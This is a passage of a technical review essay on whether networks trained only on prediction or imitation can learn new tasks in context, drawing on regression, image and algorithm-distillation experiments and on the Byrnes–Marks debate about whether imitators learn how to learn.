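Small experiments can test whether training produces the learning procedures that a network can represent. Researchers make up a family of tasks and train a network from scratch to predict the next answer in a sequence of examples, with prediction error as the only training signal. They then freeze its weights and give it a task that was not in its training data.

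### Linear functions

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on linear functions of 20 variables. For each training sequence, they drew 20 coefficients and up to 41 inputs at random and computed the answer for each input. The transformer had to predict each answer from its input and the examples before it. Training used 32 million functions, with one sequence for each.

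The model's squared error on a new function was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Least squares, the standard method for fitting such functions, reaches zero error after 20 examples, because 20 noise-free examples are enough to work out the function's 20 coefficients.

Memorisation can't explain this, because a model that had stored all 32 million functions and always used the best match would have an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a transformer on only 10,000 functions. It did nearly as well as the original, although the best match among those would give an error of about 0.5.

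The learned rule worked in some unfamiliar conditions and failed in others. In one test, every example had the same pattern of plus and minus signs, while the query usually had a different one. The error after 40 examples was only 0.004, so the transformer wasn't just copying from nearby examples. But when the inputs were three times as large as in training, the error rose to 0.58.

Other transformers learned harder families of functions. One trained on decision trees with 16 leaves had an error of 0.12 after 100 examples, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting trees. Part of this advantage came from prior knowledge, because the transformer could learn in training that only the sign of each input matters in these trees. When Garg and colleagues gave XGBoost the signs, its error fell to 0.31.

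### One step of regression by hand

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied a model small enough to take apart. It was a single layer of linear attention, which they trained on functions of 10 inputs with 10 examples each. They compared it with one step of gradient descent. Starting from coefficients of zero, one step with learning rate $\eta$ on $N$ examples gives this prediction for a query $x_q$:

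$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

A linear attention layer can compute this sum by using the inputs $x_i$ as keys and the answers $y_i$ as values.

Three examples of the rule $y = 2a - b$ have inputs $(a, b)$ of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with answers 2, −1 and 1. For the query (2, 1), the right answer is 3. The dot products of the query with the three inputs are 2, 1 and 3. Multiplying these by the answers and adding gives 4 − 1 + 3 = 6. If $\eta$ is 1, we divide by 3 and predict 2.

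A second layer can take another step if the first layer also subtracts its current prediction for each example from that example's answer. The first step produced the coefficients (1, 0), which leave errors of 1, −1 and 0 on the three examples. The sum is now 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, so the second step adds 1/3 to the prediction, making it 2.33. Each further step removes a third of the remaining error.

The trained layer made almost the same predictions as a layer with weights set by hand to carry out this step. After a simple rescaling, the average of the two sets of weights worked equally well. As inputs grew beyond the training range, both layers also lost accuracy at the same rate. This is good evidence that the trained layer learned the same rule, because two different rules could agree on inputs within the training range but would be unlikely to lose accuracy in the same way outside it.

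A trained five-layer model closely matched five steps of an improved version of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs. This supports the estimate that each layer performs about one update. The match was weaker for models with softmax attention and normalisation, which standard transformers use. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their result to explain only a limited part of how transformers learn in context.

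### How many tasks a network needs

In most of these experiments, each training sequence used a new function. Real recordings cover a limited number of tasks, so a model trained to imitate them might learn only to recognise those tasks.

Suppose that the training set contains only two functions, $y = x$ and $y = 3x$, with noise of variance 0.25 in the answers. The new task is $y = 2.2x$, and every example happens to be $x = 1$, $y = 2.2$. A model that only recognises tasks averages the two training slopes, weighted by how well each fits the examples. After one example, it gives the slope of 3 a weight of 83% and predicts a slope of 2.66. After ten, nearly all the weight is on 3, so the error in the predicted slope has grown from 0.46 to 0.80.

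Ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls its estimates slightly towards zero, can return any slope. It returns 1.76 after one example and 2.15 after ten.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, compared transformers with the recogniser and ridge regression. Their functions had eight inputs and noisy answers, and each sequence had up to 16 examples. They varied the number of functions in the training set and kept the total number of sequences at 128 million. With up to about 64 functions, the transformer behaved like the recogniser and did badly on new functions. With more functions, it became more like ridge regression.

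Training on more sequences per function made the transformer more like the recogniser when the number of functions was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, more sequences made it more like ridge regression, and it solved new functions about as well as any method could. At the threshold, the transformer had trained on each function thousands of times, so it had plenty of opportunity to memorise them.

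The threshold roughly doubled when the number of inputs doubled, reaching about 65,000 functions for 32 inputs. This growth is slow compared with the number of functions needed to cover all possibilities, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 functions. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also lowered the threshold.

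This result complicates the argument from ideal imitators. When the set of training functions is finite, the recogniser has the lowest possible training loss. The transformers that learned new functions did so because their loss stayed above that minimum, and fitting the training data more closely would have made them worse at learning new functions. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem because its prior covers every program, but a network's training data may cover far fewer.

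### Images with shuffled labels

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found a similar change with images. They made many tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they mixed the pixel values with a random linear transformation and reassigned the ten labels. A transformer read a sequence of images and labels and predicted each label before seeing it.

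When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorised them and was accurate from the first image, so further examples didn't help. With more training tasks, it showed task recognition, improving as it read examples but only on tasks from its training set. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough model, it showed task learning, improving on new tasks as well.

Kirsch and colleagues also tested transformers on other image collections. The table shows accuracy on the 100th image, after 99 labelled examples, for models trained only on versions of MNIST. Guessing would score about 10%. The gradient descent column is for an ordinary network that updates its weights once after each example.

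| Images | Transformer | Gradient descent | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 73.7% | 70.3% | 25.4% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 62.2% | 50.8% | 28.1% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 53.4% | 37.9% | 18.1% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 19.4% | 14.8% | 12.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 14.6% | 10.2% | 11.1% |

The transformer had never seen images of clothing, yet it learned to classify them faster than gradient descent did. This is strong evidence that its learning rule was fairly general, although the comparison favors the transformer a little because gradient descent usually makes many passes over its data. On photographs, the transformer was barely better than guessing. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45% when Kirsch and colleagues gave it features from a network already trained on photographs. How much the transformer could learn from 100 examples depended on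 the concepts that training had already supplied.

### Functions outside the training mixture

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested whether a transformer can go beyond the families of functions in its training data. When they trained it on two families, such as linear functions that use all the inputs and linear functions that use only two, it identified the family from the examples it was given. It then did almost as well as a transformer trained on that family alone.

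In the next experiment, a transformer trained on straight lines and sine waves had to predict a weighted sum of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when one part made up most of the sum, but when both parts mattered, they were erratic and did not fit even the examples in the context. The transformer also failed on waves with frequencies far outside the common range. About 100 such waves had appeared among a billion training sequences, too few to help.

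Training on a broader family of functions can help a model learn more kinds of functions from examples. Garg and colleagues trained one transformer on small two-layer neural networks and then tested it on linear functions. Its error was 0.34 after 20 examples and 0.01 after 100. It needed more examples than least squares but performed comparably to a small network trained on the same examples. The result is less surprising given that a two-layer network can represent any linear function.

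More recent work shows that transformers can sometimes do more than choose among the methods that suit their training tasks. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on three types of classification task, each with a different best method. They then gave it a new type, in which the label depended on whether a point lay within some distance of the origin. By their analysis, none of the three methods could do better than guessing on this type. The transformer's accuracy rose with the number of examples, though it stayed below the best possible. On the familiar types, however, its accuracy fell when the inputs came from a different distribution, which makes it less dependable than a model that chose among the three methods.

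### Why learning in context can fade

Longer training can remove the ability to learn in context. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave a transformer eight labelled images of handwritten characters and trained it to predict the label of a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, and three of the eight examples always showed the same character as the ninth image. The transformer could therefore either copy the label from the context or memorize it during training.

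To find out whether the model was relying on remembered labels, the researchers replaced the labels in the test sequences with 0 and 1, which made remembered labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose and then fell, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study missed the decline because it stopped training at 500,000 steps, before the peak. Making the network deeper didn't prevent the decline. Using more characters slowed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to stop it.

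Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, give a simple reason for fading. Memory improves each time an item reappears, but copying from context may not. If there are $C$ possible labels and the network has seen an item $n$ times, the best possible memory has an extra loss of roughly

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln n}{n}$$

With ten labels, the loss from memory is about 0.21 after an item has been seen 100 times and 0.03 after 1,000. Copying has a minimum loss if the network can't completely ignore irrelevant examples. This minimum is about 0.13 in one setting of the simplified model, with eight examples, half of them irrelevant. Memory therefore achieves a lower loss than copying somewhere between 100 and 1,000 sightings, and rare items take longest to reach that point.

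Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation doesn't cover the handwriting experiment, because copying alone could solve that task. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) investigated this case with a two-layer transformer in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. By the end of training, the transformer remembered which label belonged to each character, but it could produce that label only if it appeared somewhere in the context. When the researchers swapped the two labels in a context, the transformer at first followed the swap but, after more training, gave the original label.

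The two strategies used the same second layer, and changes in the first caused the switch. Sharing the second layer helped copying develop. When only copying could solve the task, the transformer made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly once the researchers gave it a second layer from a transformer that had finished training on the original task. Kirsch and colleagues saw a similar delay, with training loss barely moving for about 35,000 steps. The delay disappeared when they used the same labelling for part of each batch, which gave the transformer something easy to memorise first.

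In the original data, the matching example was a different drawing of the same character. When Singh and colleagues used exactly the same drawing instead, copying became easier and persisted in both the small transformer and a 12-layer one.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains both the task threshold and the fading as a trade-off between loss and complexity. A general rule is simpler than a long list of memorised tasks, so the network adopts the rule first. As training continues, the list's lower loss comes to outweigh its complexity. With three fitted constants, the paper's model predicted the outputs of transformers almost perfectly in three kinds of experiment. The model also implied that the time before fading grows faster than the number of tasks, and the experiments showed the same pattern.

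The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found may therefore move with more training. It didn't move when they trained a smaller transformer for four times as long, but with so many tasks, fading might take much longer than that. Garg and colleagues' success with 10,000 functions might also have faded with more training.

A model trained by imitation faces the same risk if it trains many times on the same learning histories, because it can lower its loss by recognising each history. More varied histories should delay this.

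### More examples than in training

A learning rule is much more useful if it keeps working when the context is longer than any in training. None of these experiments on regression and images shows that a learned rule does this. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on linear functions and tested it with at most 40 examples, which is within its training length. Raventós and colleagues used up to 16 examples in both training and testing. Kirsch and colleagues report better final predictions with longer contexts, but they lengthened the training sequences too.

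The random-program experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues did test longer sequences, and the transformers performed badly at four times the training length. So there is no good evidence here that a transformer keeps improving past its training length, and there is some evidence that it can fail well before ten times that length.

The hand calculation shows one way a learned rule can break. A linear attention layer trained on three examples has the division by three built into its weights. If we repeat each example three times, the sum grows from 6 to 18 but the layer still divides by three, so its prediction rises from 2 to 6, although the right answer is 3. Softmax attention avoids this error because its shares always add up to one. But many transformers, including the one Kirsch and colleagues used, learn a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and training never adjusts the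 vectors for positions it doesn't reach.

LSTMs handled long sequences better in the random-program experiments, but they learned far less from the images. Kirsch and colleagues attribute the weaker image results to the LSTMs' small internal state. Across several architectures, the size of a network's state was a better predictor of how well it learned in context than its number of weights.

### Action, exploration and new concepts

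These experiments show that training on prediction alone can produce a frozen network that learns tasks absent from its training data. Byrnes's argument allows for this because it concerns learning that takes weeks or years. The result counts against the stronger view that a frozen predictor can only recognise tasks it was trained on.

Predicting answers is easier than imitating a learner that acts. In regression, the context supplies the right answer after every guess, but a player choosing between levers sees only the payout of the lever it pulled. The regression network can also learn everything it needs from random inputs it didn't choose, while the player has to try a lever to learn anything about it.

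The training signal also differs, because the answers in a regression sequence are correct from the start, apart from noise. The network therefore lowers its loss by learning as fast as it can, whereas a network trained to imitate a beginner has to match the beginner's pace.

The tasks also leave little room for concepts that build on one another. Each sequence contains one function, and 20 noise-free examples are enough to determine a linear function of 20 inputs. The closest test of this kind of learning used the sum of a line and a wave. It required the transformer to combine two kinds of function it had already learned, and the transformer failed. That transformer was small and had never trained on sums, so a larger one with broader training might succeed.

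A better test would put several functions in one context and build each new one from those before it. If the network has learned to build on its own concepts, it should need fewer examples to learn the later functions than it would if each appeared alone.

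## Experiments on imitating reinforcement learning algorithms

Algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022, is the most direct test so far of whether imitation can copy a learning process. Byrnes and Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, doubt that the models trained this way have learned how to learn.

### From learning histories to a frozen learner

The method starts with a source algorithm, an ordinary reinforcement learner that updates its weights as it learns. Laskin and colleagues trained it from scratch thousands of times on related tasks, each time until it played about as well as possible. They saved every observation, action and reward in order. The record of each run, called a learning history, covers hundreds or thousands of attempts, or episodes.

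Laskin and colleagues then trained a transformer on stretches of these histories. The loss is the same as in behavioural cloning, except that the transformer predicts each action from earlier episodes as well as the current observation. Because the source plays a little better in later episodes, the transformer has to predict moves that are slightly better than the earlier ones in its context. They argue that this forces it to learn how the source improves.

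Finally, they froze the weights and gave the transformer a new task and an empty context. It chose an action, the environment returned a reward and a new observation, and all of these went into the context. Once the context was full, the oldest steps dropped out. Any improvement from one episode to the next had to come from the context, so the context had to be long enough to show some improvement. In one of the tasks, learning began to appear when the context covered about one episode, and near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes.

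### Levers, dark rooms and a water maze

The simplest source was UCB (Upper Confidence Bound), a classic method for choosing between levers. A common version gives lever $i$ the score

$$\bar r_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}$$

and pulls the lever with the highest score. Here $\bar r_i$ is the lever's average payout, $n_i$ is the number of times it has been pulled and $t$ is the total number of pulls. Suppose lever A has paid on six of ten pulls and lever B on two of four. A scores 0.60 + 0.73 = 1.33 and B scores 0.50 + 1.15 = 1.65, so UCB tries B again because there is less evidence about it.

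The imitator of UCB learned which levers gave rewards even when the machines differed from those in training. Rewards favoured odd-numbered levers 95% of the time in training and even-numbered levers 95% of the time in the test. The imitator still did nearly as well as UCB, while a network trained by reward with the *RL²* method did well only on machines like those in training. But UCB is easy to copy because its next pull depends only on averages and counts, which attention can work out in parallel, so the limit on serial depth hardly matters.

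The other tasks involve finding things. In Dark Room, a player starts at the centre of a 9 × 9 grid and sees only its own coordinates. It gets a reward for every step it spends on a hidden goal, and each episode lasts 20 steps. A harder version has a 17 × 17 grid and gives one reward per episode. In Dark Key-to-Door, the player has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, so there are 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. The water maze is a three-dimensional room with a hidden platform, and the player sees the room only through images.

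The imitators learned in all of these. In Key-to-Door, they trained on fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 tasks and came close to the best possible score on tasks that were mostly new to them. The number of training tasks made a large difference, as it did in the regression and image experiments. Imitators trained on 18 tasks or fewer learned nothing on new ones, those trained on 37 to 151 learned a little, and the best had trained on 1,212 or 2,424. The ability to learn new tasks can also fade during training, as it did in the handwriting experiments. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) lists this among the method's drawbacks.

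Laskin and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer only on records of experts. Its scores stayed flat or fell in both versions of Dark Room and in the water maze. In another comparison, they filled each model's context with play from a half-trained agent. The model trained on experts kept playing at roughly that agent's level, while the model trained on learners improved until it was nearly optimal.

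### Why the imitator learned faster than its source

Laskin and colleagues also found that their imitators needed fewer episodes than the source algorithm. Much of this advantage comes from how they prepared the recordings. For the dark rooms, the source was A3C, an algorithm that runs many players at once and pools their experience. They used 100 players and recorded each one separately. Each player also learned from the other 99, so its recording shows far faster progress than a lone player could make.

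They also tested a source with a single player, but kept only every tenth of its 2,000 episodes. The shortened recordings show the same progress in 200 episodes. A model that exactly imitated either kind of recording would learn faster than the source, and explaining the faster learning would not require a new learning algorithm.

Given this result, the imitator is probably not running the source's update rule. It plays alone, without the other 99 players or the missing nine out of every ten episodes, so it has to learn more from each episode than the source did. It can do this because it learned in training what the rooms have in common, whereas the source starts each room without that knowledge.

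The source algorithm eventually scored slightly higher than the imitator, but it needed separate weights for every task, while one imitator with frozen weights handled them all.

### One reward is enough

Soon after the paper appeared, Marks objected that its tasks were too simple and too similar. In Dark Room, the goal stays in the same place from one episode to the next, so the imitator can wander until the context contains a reward, then go back to the cell where it got the reward. Marks suspects that the imitators learned roughly this rule, along with a few habits such as playing badly when the play in the context looks like a beginner's.

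A player can search the whole room in four episodes by covering 20 new cells in each. After that, it only has to remember which of the 81 cells holds the goal, which takes about 6.3 bits. Key-to-Door takes 12.7 bits, while the weights of the 2013 Atari network take up about 11 million. A frozen model can therefore easily learn what it needs to know in these rooms without imitating a process that changes a network's weights.

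The comparison with experts doesn't refute Marks's explanation. Experts reach the goal in every episode, so their records never show what to do after a failure, and training on them doesn't teach a transformer to make its moves depend on rewards. Marks expects such a model to pick a cell and keep returning to it, much as the imitator of lever experts keeps pulling the same lever. The learners' records contain both failures and successes, which is enough to teach a model to return to the cell where it last got a reward. Marks agrees with Laskin and colleagues that the imitator of experts fails because its training data contained no exploration, but he argues that the imitator of learners may explore only by copying an incompetent player until something works.

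Marks said he would have been persuaded if an imitator had succeeded at a different kind of task, for example if one trained on Dark Room had learned to collect keys and unlock boxes. None of the experiments tested this. Still, returning to the last reward is a way of learning from experience, and it works for goals that weren't in the training data. By the definitions used so far, it is task learning, but for a very narrow family of tasks.

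### Recordings without a learner

Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, produced the same ability without recording any learner. For the dark rooms, they used a program that knew where the goal was and replaced a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its moves with random ones. Each recording began with $\varepsilon = 1$, so every move was random, and $\varepsilon$ then fell gradually to zero, so the play looked like a learner's. Imitators trained on these recordings learned to find goals they had never seen.

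This weakens the evidence that algorithm distillation copies the source algorithm. If an imitator can learn to find goals from a simulated learning process, finding goals doesn't show that it has learned the update rule of a real learning algorithm.

Zisman and colleagues also made recordings in which $\varepsilon$ never reached zero, so even the best play was poor. The imitators did much better than the best play they had seen:

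| Task | Best play in the recordings | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Water maze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

The best recorded play reached about 40% of the optimum in Dark Room and 50% in the other two. But the recordings still contained the whole solution, mixed with random moves. Suppose a player has five possible moves, only one of them right, and that it chooses the right move half the time and a random move the other half. It makes the right move 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, so an imitator that always chose the most likely move would always choose correctly. Imitators of weak chess players also beat them by removing noise in this way, and this may account for much of the improvement here.

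The imitators did not learn a part of the solution that was mostly missing from the recordings. When Zisman and colleagues limited the play in Key-to-Door to 15% of the optimum, the recordings rarely showed the player reaching the door, and the imitator learned to find the key but not the door. A3C had learned this task from rewards alone.

The imitator's performance also depended on how quickly the recordings showed improvement. In Key-to-Door, it did best when $\varepsilon$ fell over 2,000 episodes. With 200 episodes there was probably too little exploration to learn from, and with 10,000 the improvement was so slow that it was hardly visible in a limited context. A person's progress over several years would be much harder to see in a context that covered a few days.

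### Optimal actions, planning and better recordings

Some well-known successors to algorithm distillation do not purely imitate a learner. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which Jonathan Lee and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts the best action for the current situation from a record of play. On the lever machines, the context might contain random pulls and their payouts, with the best lever as the target. Repeating earlier pulls wouldn't help, so the model has to use the payouts. The model is still trained by prediction, with no reward in the loss, but somebody must already know the best action for every training task, and the training data doesn't show how a learner finds it.

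In-context planning gives reward a larger role. *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns to imitate the source's actions and to predict the next observation and reward. When it plays, it simulates several possible futures and chooses the action with the best predicted result. It can therefore outperform the source by planning, even if it has learned nothing about how the source improves.

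Chen and colleagues' own method keeps the imitation loss unchanged but uses rewards to select the learning histories. It is more likely to keep a history if the learner's scores rose a lot and seldom fell. On four dark-room tasks, this raised the average score of algorithm distillation by 8.8%. When 30% of the histories came from players that acted at random, the gain was 27.8%. On eight robot-arm tasks, it was 11.7%. These gains suggest that the imitators inherit weaknesses from whatever they copy, as expected with an imitation loss. A learner with its own good update rule should depend less on the quality of the examples.

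### Longer memories

A context of a few episodes covers only a small part of a history that contains thousands. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive a formula that helps explain why this matters. If $x$ is the record so far and $\phi$ is the source algorithm, the ideal imitator chooses action $a$ with probability

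$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_M P(M \mid x)\, P_\phi(a \mid x, M)$$

where the sum covers the training tasks $M$. The imitator in effect guesses which task it faces and does what the source would do there.

If $x$ contains everything the source has experienced, the guess makes no difference. The source has no other information about the task, so its action depends only on $x$, and the formula reduces to copying the source. But if $x$ covers only the last few episodes, the imitator has to infer what the source had learned before them. Information about the training tasks helps a great deal with this. Short contexts therefore encourage an imitator to recognise tasks, even when the recordings come from a real learner.

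Ma and colleagues extend the model's memory by compressing it. Whenever the context fills up, a second transformer summarises it in a fixed number of vectors and combines them with the previous summary. The model keeps the most recent steps in full. Because each summary builds on the one before, the number of computations the model can perform in sequence grows with the length of the record, as in a recurrent network.

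In one experiment, the model pulled levers on a machine 50 times, went through a series of meaningless steps with no rewards, and then made 50 more pulls on the same machine. In training, this interruption always lasted 50 steps. Ordinary algorithm distillation with a short context lost the first 50 pulls and had to explore again. With a long context it retained them, but it did much worse when the interruption grew to 100 or 200 steps. The version with compressed memory matched UCB, the algorithm it was trained to imitate, at both of these longer lengths.

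This is better evidence of task learning than Dark Room provides, because the payouts were noisy and the model had to combine results from many pulls to identify the best lever. It also shows that a learned memory can work for longer than it did in training. But the number of useful pulls was always 100, so the model never had to keep learning for longer than its source had.

Compression also reduced the computation needed for each action, to 19% of what ordinary algorithm distillation used in Dark Room and 7% in the robot-arm tasks. In Key-to-Door, the compressed model did better than ordinary algorithm distillation but worse than DPT. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap with DPT to a poor source algorithm, whose faults both distilled models share. DPT avoids those faults because it trains on optimal actions.

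### Copying the update rule itself

All of these imitators see what a learner does and have to work out how it changes. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, removed that difficulty by training a transformer to predict the learner's new weights. One of their two demonstrators was SARSA, a reinforcement learning algorithm closely related to the one in the deep Q network. After $n$ steps of play, it changes its weights $w$ to

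$$w + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\left[r_{i+1} + \gamma\, w\cdot\phi_{i+1} - w\cdot\phi_i\right]\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a list of numbers that describes the situation and action at step $i$, and $w \cdot \phi_i$ is the learner's estimate of the reward to come. The bracket is the error in that estimate. Suppose the estimate was 1.0, the reward was 1, the next estimate is 2.0 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The error is then 1 + 0.5 × 2.0 − 1.0 = 1. If each pair of situation and action has its own weight, this step with $\alpha = 0.2$ raises the estimate to 1.2.

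Their transformer had a single layer of linear attention. They trained it on 5,000 randomly generated tasks, each with nine situations and four actions, and penalised it for any difference between its output and SARSA's new weights. They then ran it on 100 new tasks, using its own output to choose the next actions. Its scores followed SARSA's closely throughout. Without further training, the transformer also matched SARSA on a task with a different structure, in which the player must find a safe path around a cliff.

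The trained weights had the pattern that Liang and Lai had worked out by hand for this update. This is much stronger evidence than similar scores because it shows how the transformer computes its output. Training had to set about 5,300 numbers that affect the result, whereas in the lever example, where imitation chose a learner from a family, it found only one, the learning rate $\alpha$. Imitation can therefore recover a complete update rule, at least a simple one, if the target is the learner's weights.

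Ordinary recordings don't include those weights. Liang and Lai also arranged the inputs so that one layer could compute the update. When they trained a transformer on a different algorithm, actor-critic, and left out a quantity they had previously calculated for the model, the transformer no longer recovered the exact rule. Their proof that training succeeds assumes that training starts close to the right answer.

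The learning takes place partly outside the transformer's activations. After each update, an ordinary program saves the new weights, uses them to play and puts them into the next prompt. The transformer is frozen, but the weights saved by the program keep changing. This fits Byrnes's view that something has to carry out the updates, and supports Wyeth's view that imitation can supply the rule for making them. The descriptions $\phi_i$ never change, so the system can't invent new concepts.

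### More varied tasks and the dispute over a graph

Two lines of research address Marks's complaint about similar tasks more directly. In *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (2023), Kirsch and colleagues recorded PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on a single task, then scrambled the observations and actions in many random ways so that each version looked like a new task. They also tested the imitator on other control tasks. Fan Wang and colleagues trained a system called OmniRL on randomly generated decision problems, and it then learned standard benchmark tasks that were not in its training data.

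A reader offered both as counterexamples to Byrnes's post and pointed to a graph in which the imitator from the 2023 paper scored far higher than PPO. Byrnes replied that PPO did no better than a random player in the 31 episodes shown. He argued that the imitator couldn't have learned to improve by copying a player that wasn't improving, so it must have trained on later episodes that the graph left out. The reader agreed. The recordings apparently skipped most episodes, so they covered a run about eight times as long as the graph did. The graph therefore couldn't show whether the imitator had beaten the best play in its training data.

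Byrnes compared this to watching a friend play a video game. The friend needs 20 attempts to defeat a difficult enemy, mostly because it takes that long to find its weak point. Someone watching might then win on their second attempt. The watcher has learned how to defeat that enemy, but not how to learn. Byrnes thinks research on algorithm distillation regularly confuses the two. He made a similar complaint about the 2025 version built on Mamba, a recurrent architecture. He said none of four learning curves showed the imitator doing better than the play it had seen in its context.

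The comparison works well for Dark Room and for faster learning in general, but less well for results on tasks outside the training data, since the watcher in the story faces the same enemy as the friend. Byrnes also doubted those results, because the graphs included no score for a random player and PPO did suspiciously badly. The reader still thought they showed some transfer, but was less confident than before. OmniRL is less open to this objection because its test problems differ more from its training problems. But it handles only discrete observations and actions, and the reader acknowledged that it did no better than a decent PPO learner trained on each task separately.

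### Stopping the recordings early

Byrnes proposed a test that would distinguish between the two explanations. The recordings of PPO would end well before it had finished improving, to see whether the imitator surpasses the best play in them. Like the AlphaZero test, this one requires the imitator to do more than copy the recorded play, but it takes much less compute.

None of these studies ran the test in that form. Laskin and colleagues couldn't have seen the effect, because they recorded their sources until the sources were playing nearly as well as possible. Chen and colleagues came close to running the test when they trained on only the first half of each PPO history. Even with these shortened histories, selecting the better ones raised the average score of algorithm distillation by 11.2%. But they were measuring the benefit of selection, and they compared the imitators with each other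 rather than with the best play in the shortened histories.

Zisman and colleagues compared their imitators with the best play in the recordings, and the imitators far exceeded it. But the demonstrators were capable players with random mistakes added, so the recordings already contained the better play. A learner partway through training hasn't found it yet. The imitator that never learned to reach the door is closer to that situation, and it failed. Even this isn't a proper test, because the recordings contained no learning process for it to copy.

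One informal experiment suggests otherwise. A reader of Byrnes's post trained an LSTM to imitate UCB for 50 pulls and reported that it kept learning until the 100th. This is closer to the proposed test than anything in the published papers, because the recordings came from a real learner and stopped early. But UCB applies the same short formula at every pull, and the reader didn't report how much the LSTM improved after the 50th.

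The published papers don't report an imitator discovering a clever new strategy, and Byrnes takes this as a sign that the imitators would fail. He argues that any researcher who saw it happen would have built the whole paper around it. Zisman and colleagues give this argument some support, since they put their imitator's advantage over its demonstrator in the abstract. But most of these researchers wanted high scores on new tasks, and cutting off the best part of their data would have worked against that.

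The result would also depend on the task. In Dark Room, a half-trained learner might find the goal in one episode out of three. An imitator that returned to where it last found a reward would soon do better, so passing the test there would show little. A more demanding task would have several stages, and the recordings would end before the learner had mastered the later ones. Failure could also be misleading, because transformers often perform poorly on sequences longer than those in training. Researchers could reduce this problem by adding full-length histories from other tasks to the training data.

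### How far the learning goes

The table gives the highest grade that each result supports, and the main reason for not placing it higher.

| Result | Grade | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitators of experts, Laskin and colleagues | Below reliable task learning | Their moves hardly depend on rewards |
| Dark rooms and water maze, Laskin and colleagues | Task learning | One success reveals most of the answer |
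| Recordings with added noise, Zisman and colleagues | Task learning | Skills missing from the recordings stay missing |
| Interrupted lever machines, Ma and colleagues | Task learning | There is little left to learn after 100 pulls |
| Predicting new weights, Liang and Lai | Task learning | The concepts are fixed and a separate program stores the weights |
| OmniRL | Task learning, over a wider range | It does no better than PPO trained on the task |

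Some of the better scores may still depend partly on task recognition, particularly in Dark Room, where the training data covered most of the 81 possible goals. The results on the interrupted lever machines are harder to explain that way, because each lever's average payout could take any value between 0 and 1.

No result in the table shows open-ended learning. That would require an imitator to use one discovery to make another, and most of these tasks contain only one thing to discover. Key-to-Door has two stages, but finding the key doesn't help the player work out where the door is. The experiments are therefore a weak test of Byrnes's central claim. They do contradict any broader claim that a model trained only to imitate can't learn from its own rewards.

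## Experiments that give language models unfamiliar material

In algorithm distillation, researchers choose exactly what the network trains on. Language models train on so much text that a good answer may come from memory, so a test of what they learn from context needs material that was not in their training data. Most of the models in these studies are also finished chatbots, not base models, so training with rewards may have produced some of their ability.

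### Tasks in arbitrary symbols

Adrian de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, begins with a definition. A learner $f$ has learned a task if its error on a test set $E$ satisfies

$$\Pr\left[\text{error}(f, E) \le \varepsilon\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

even when the test questions come from a different distribution than the examples. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner must get at least 90% of the answers right on at least 95% of test sets. In-context learning can meet this definition in principle, because the definition doesn't require a learner to store anything in its weights.

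De Wynter tested this in practice with nine tasks, such as deciding whether a string has an even number of zeros or whether a path leads out of a maze. A program generated new strings for each task, with as little natural language as possible. In some prompts, random words replaced the instructions. De Wynter deliberately made one label in 20 wrong to check for memorisation. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral Instruct and Phi-3.5 Instruct each made 1.89 million predictions from up to 100 examples. All four are chat models, and OpenAI had trained the two GPT-4 models partly with rewards.

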